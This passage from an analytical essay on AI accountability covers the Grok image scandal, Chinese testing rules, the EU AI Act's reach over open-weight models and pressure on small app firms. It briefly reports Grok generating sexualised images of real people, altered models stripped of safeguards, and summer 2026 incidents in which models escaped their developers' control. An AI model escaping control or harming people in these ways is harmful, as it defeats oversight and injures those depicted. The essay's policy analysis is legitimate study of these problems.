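X sells advertising, so a boycott could have hurt it, as one did after Musk bought the company in 2022. In January 2026, Spitfire News found little reaction to the Grok images from advertisers or investors. The $20 billion funding round closed at the height of the scandal, although investors had presumably agreed to most of it earlier.

That month, X's head of advertising said that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had come back, according to Digiday's *‘More focused on advertising than ever before’*. Media buyers were sceptical. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* suggests that many companies spent only enough to avoid trouble with Musk, who had threatened legal action against some of those that left. The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* describes political pressure on brands to keep spending. Grant and Keohane's argument depends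 on customers being free to leave, but an advertiser that feared a lawsuit or an angry administration was not. Companies that had already left, or were spending very little, also had no further sanction to impose.

Ordinary users were even less likely to discipline xAI, because its customers made the images, often of people who were not customers themselves. A Nike customer who disliked sweatshops could buy other shoes, but a woman whose photo somebody else had altered had no purchase to cancel.

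Musk's control made it easier for the company to ignore criticism. Vergnolle cites a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. That is unproven, but notoriety can attract users as well as repel them. xAI also had few staff to respond to criticism. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and the company answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Keohane (2008) argued in *Complex accountability and power in global governance* that firms need standing links with advocacy groups and other firms to respond quickly to new demands. xAI's links were weak, so it made its main concessions after the threats had become serious.

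### What Chinese regulators require

DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both are based in China, where the Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator of chatbots. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to prevent illegal content, respect intellectual property and personal data, and act on complaints. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before the public can use it.

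A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subverting the state to discrimination and leaking trade secrets, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a list of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. To stop companies from passing by making a model refuse everything, the standard includes a third list, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions on it.

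Chinese regulators check models before release, which California's SB 53 does not require. They can also order a company to suspend its service. But the checks mainly concern what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, including about politics, rather than whether an agent might escape its developer's control. The authorities published a safety framework in 2025 that discusses loss of control and the misuse of open models, but companies don't have to follow it.

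The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to research or to services offered only abroad, and it is unclear how far they cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to run. DeepSeek could face strict controls on its Chinese app and much lighter ones on the model that a programmer in Brazil downloads.

### What the European Union can reach

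The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations are usually exempt from several of its duties.

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how much this threshold can leave out. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each one. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying these two numbers by six:

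6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about a third of the EU's threshold, although V3 competed with the best American models of its time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on, for example, its abilities or number of users. Otherwise, the developer of an open model does not have to document the model for the AI Office or appoint a representative in the EU.

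European officials have had some success regulating DeepSeek's app. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing its questions, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. A year later, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised to warn users more clearly that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek evidently saw some value in access to the Italian market.

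These measures did not affect the downloaded models. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 everywhere in one evening because the model ran on computers it controlled or rented. If the Commission ordered DeepSeek to recall an open model, DeepSeek could remove its own copy and stop updating the model, but thousands of other copies might remain, including versions that users had altered to remove safeguards. Officials would have to pursue the businesses that ran those copies. A European bank that builds a service on an open model is much easier to reach than the model's developer, though an anonymous hacker is not.

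The Commission faces separate problems when a developer is based outside Europe and when it releases open weights. Mistral also releases open models, but it is a French company with offices and customers in the EU, so the Commission could fine it and collect the money. The Commission could not retrieve Mistral's published models any more easily than DeepSeek's.

The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military, so Zhipu could not get off the list through better safety testing. Zhipu has listed its shares in Hong Kong and must now publish accounts, but its safety grade still fell in 2026.

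### Small app firms

Small consumer apps are vulnerable once somebody acts against them, because they usually depend on one product, a few investors, two app stores and often another company's model. Character.AI withdrew the feature that most attracted teenagers under pressure from lawsuits and publicity. In 2025 Italy fined the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for breaching data protection law, an amount that would be negligible for Google.

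Apps that undress people in photos had been available since 2023, some of them in Apple's and Google's stores, but they caused far less outcry than Grok. This was partly because Grok in early January was producing 84 times as many sexualised images as the five largest deepfake websites combined. The apps probably also drew less attention because their makers were not famous. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in 2024, some of the operators were abroad and some were unidentified. An operator that loses its website or its place in an app store can return under another name, which xAI could not easily do.

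### How well the brand-name prediction holds

Grant and Keohane's prediction fits the pattern of which developers attract attention. Grok's fame drew journalists and politicians to something smaller apps had done for years, and consumer exposure helps explain why OpenAI faces so many lawsuits. The prediction also fits the data contractors, who seem to have lost few customers over their treatment of workers.

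A developer's consumer profile is a better guide to how much public attention it gets than to the effects of that attention. xAI had a consumer brand, a media company and one of the world's most famous owners, yet public anger did not make it fix the problem properly. Apple and several governments had more effect because they controlled access to customers. Anthropic had fewer consumers than OpenAI but faced heavier penalties. The three most open developers in the Stanford transparency index sold mainly to businesses.

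These exceptions do not refute the prediction, which concerned only market and reputational pressure and so does not cover, for example, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Grok case is a more direct challenge, but it also suggests when the prediction should hold. A consumer brand makes a company vulnerable if its customers object to the harm, can easily switch and matter to its owner. Advertisers could not easily leave X, many of Grok's users wanted the images, and Musk could withstand losing some of both.

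There are too few leading developers to tell which of these conditions matters most. Even if each of the six features that seem to matter (consumer exposure, other income, owner control, government contracts, place of establishment and whether a model can be recalled) were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations and only about ten developers to compare. The features also occur together. xAI is founder-controlled, politically connected and joined to a social network, so nobody can tell from its case alone what an equally controlled but less connected company would have done.

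Developers can also move between categories. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and SpaceX absorbed xAI during the Grok scandal. Journalists and researchers also look harder at well-known companies, which distorts the evidence. Small firms may seem to face little pressure partly because nobody has recorded what they did wrong.

A better test would compare companies that caused the same harm at about the same time. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 come closest to this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that models had escaped their control. California sued only OpenAI, which had the best-known chatbot but had also caused the most serious known break-in.
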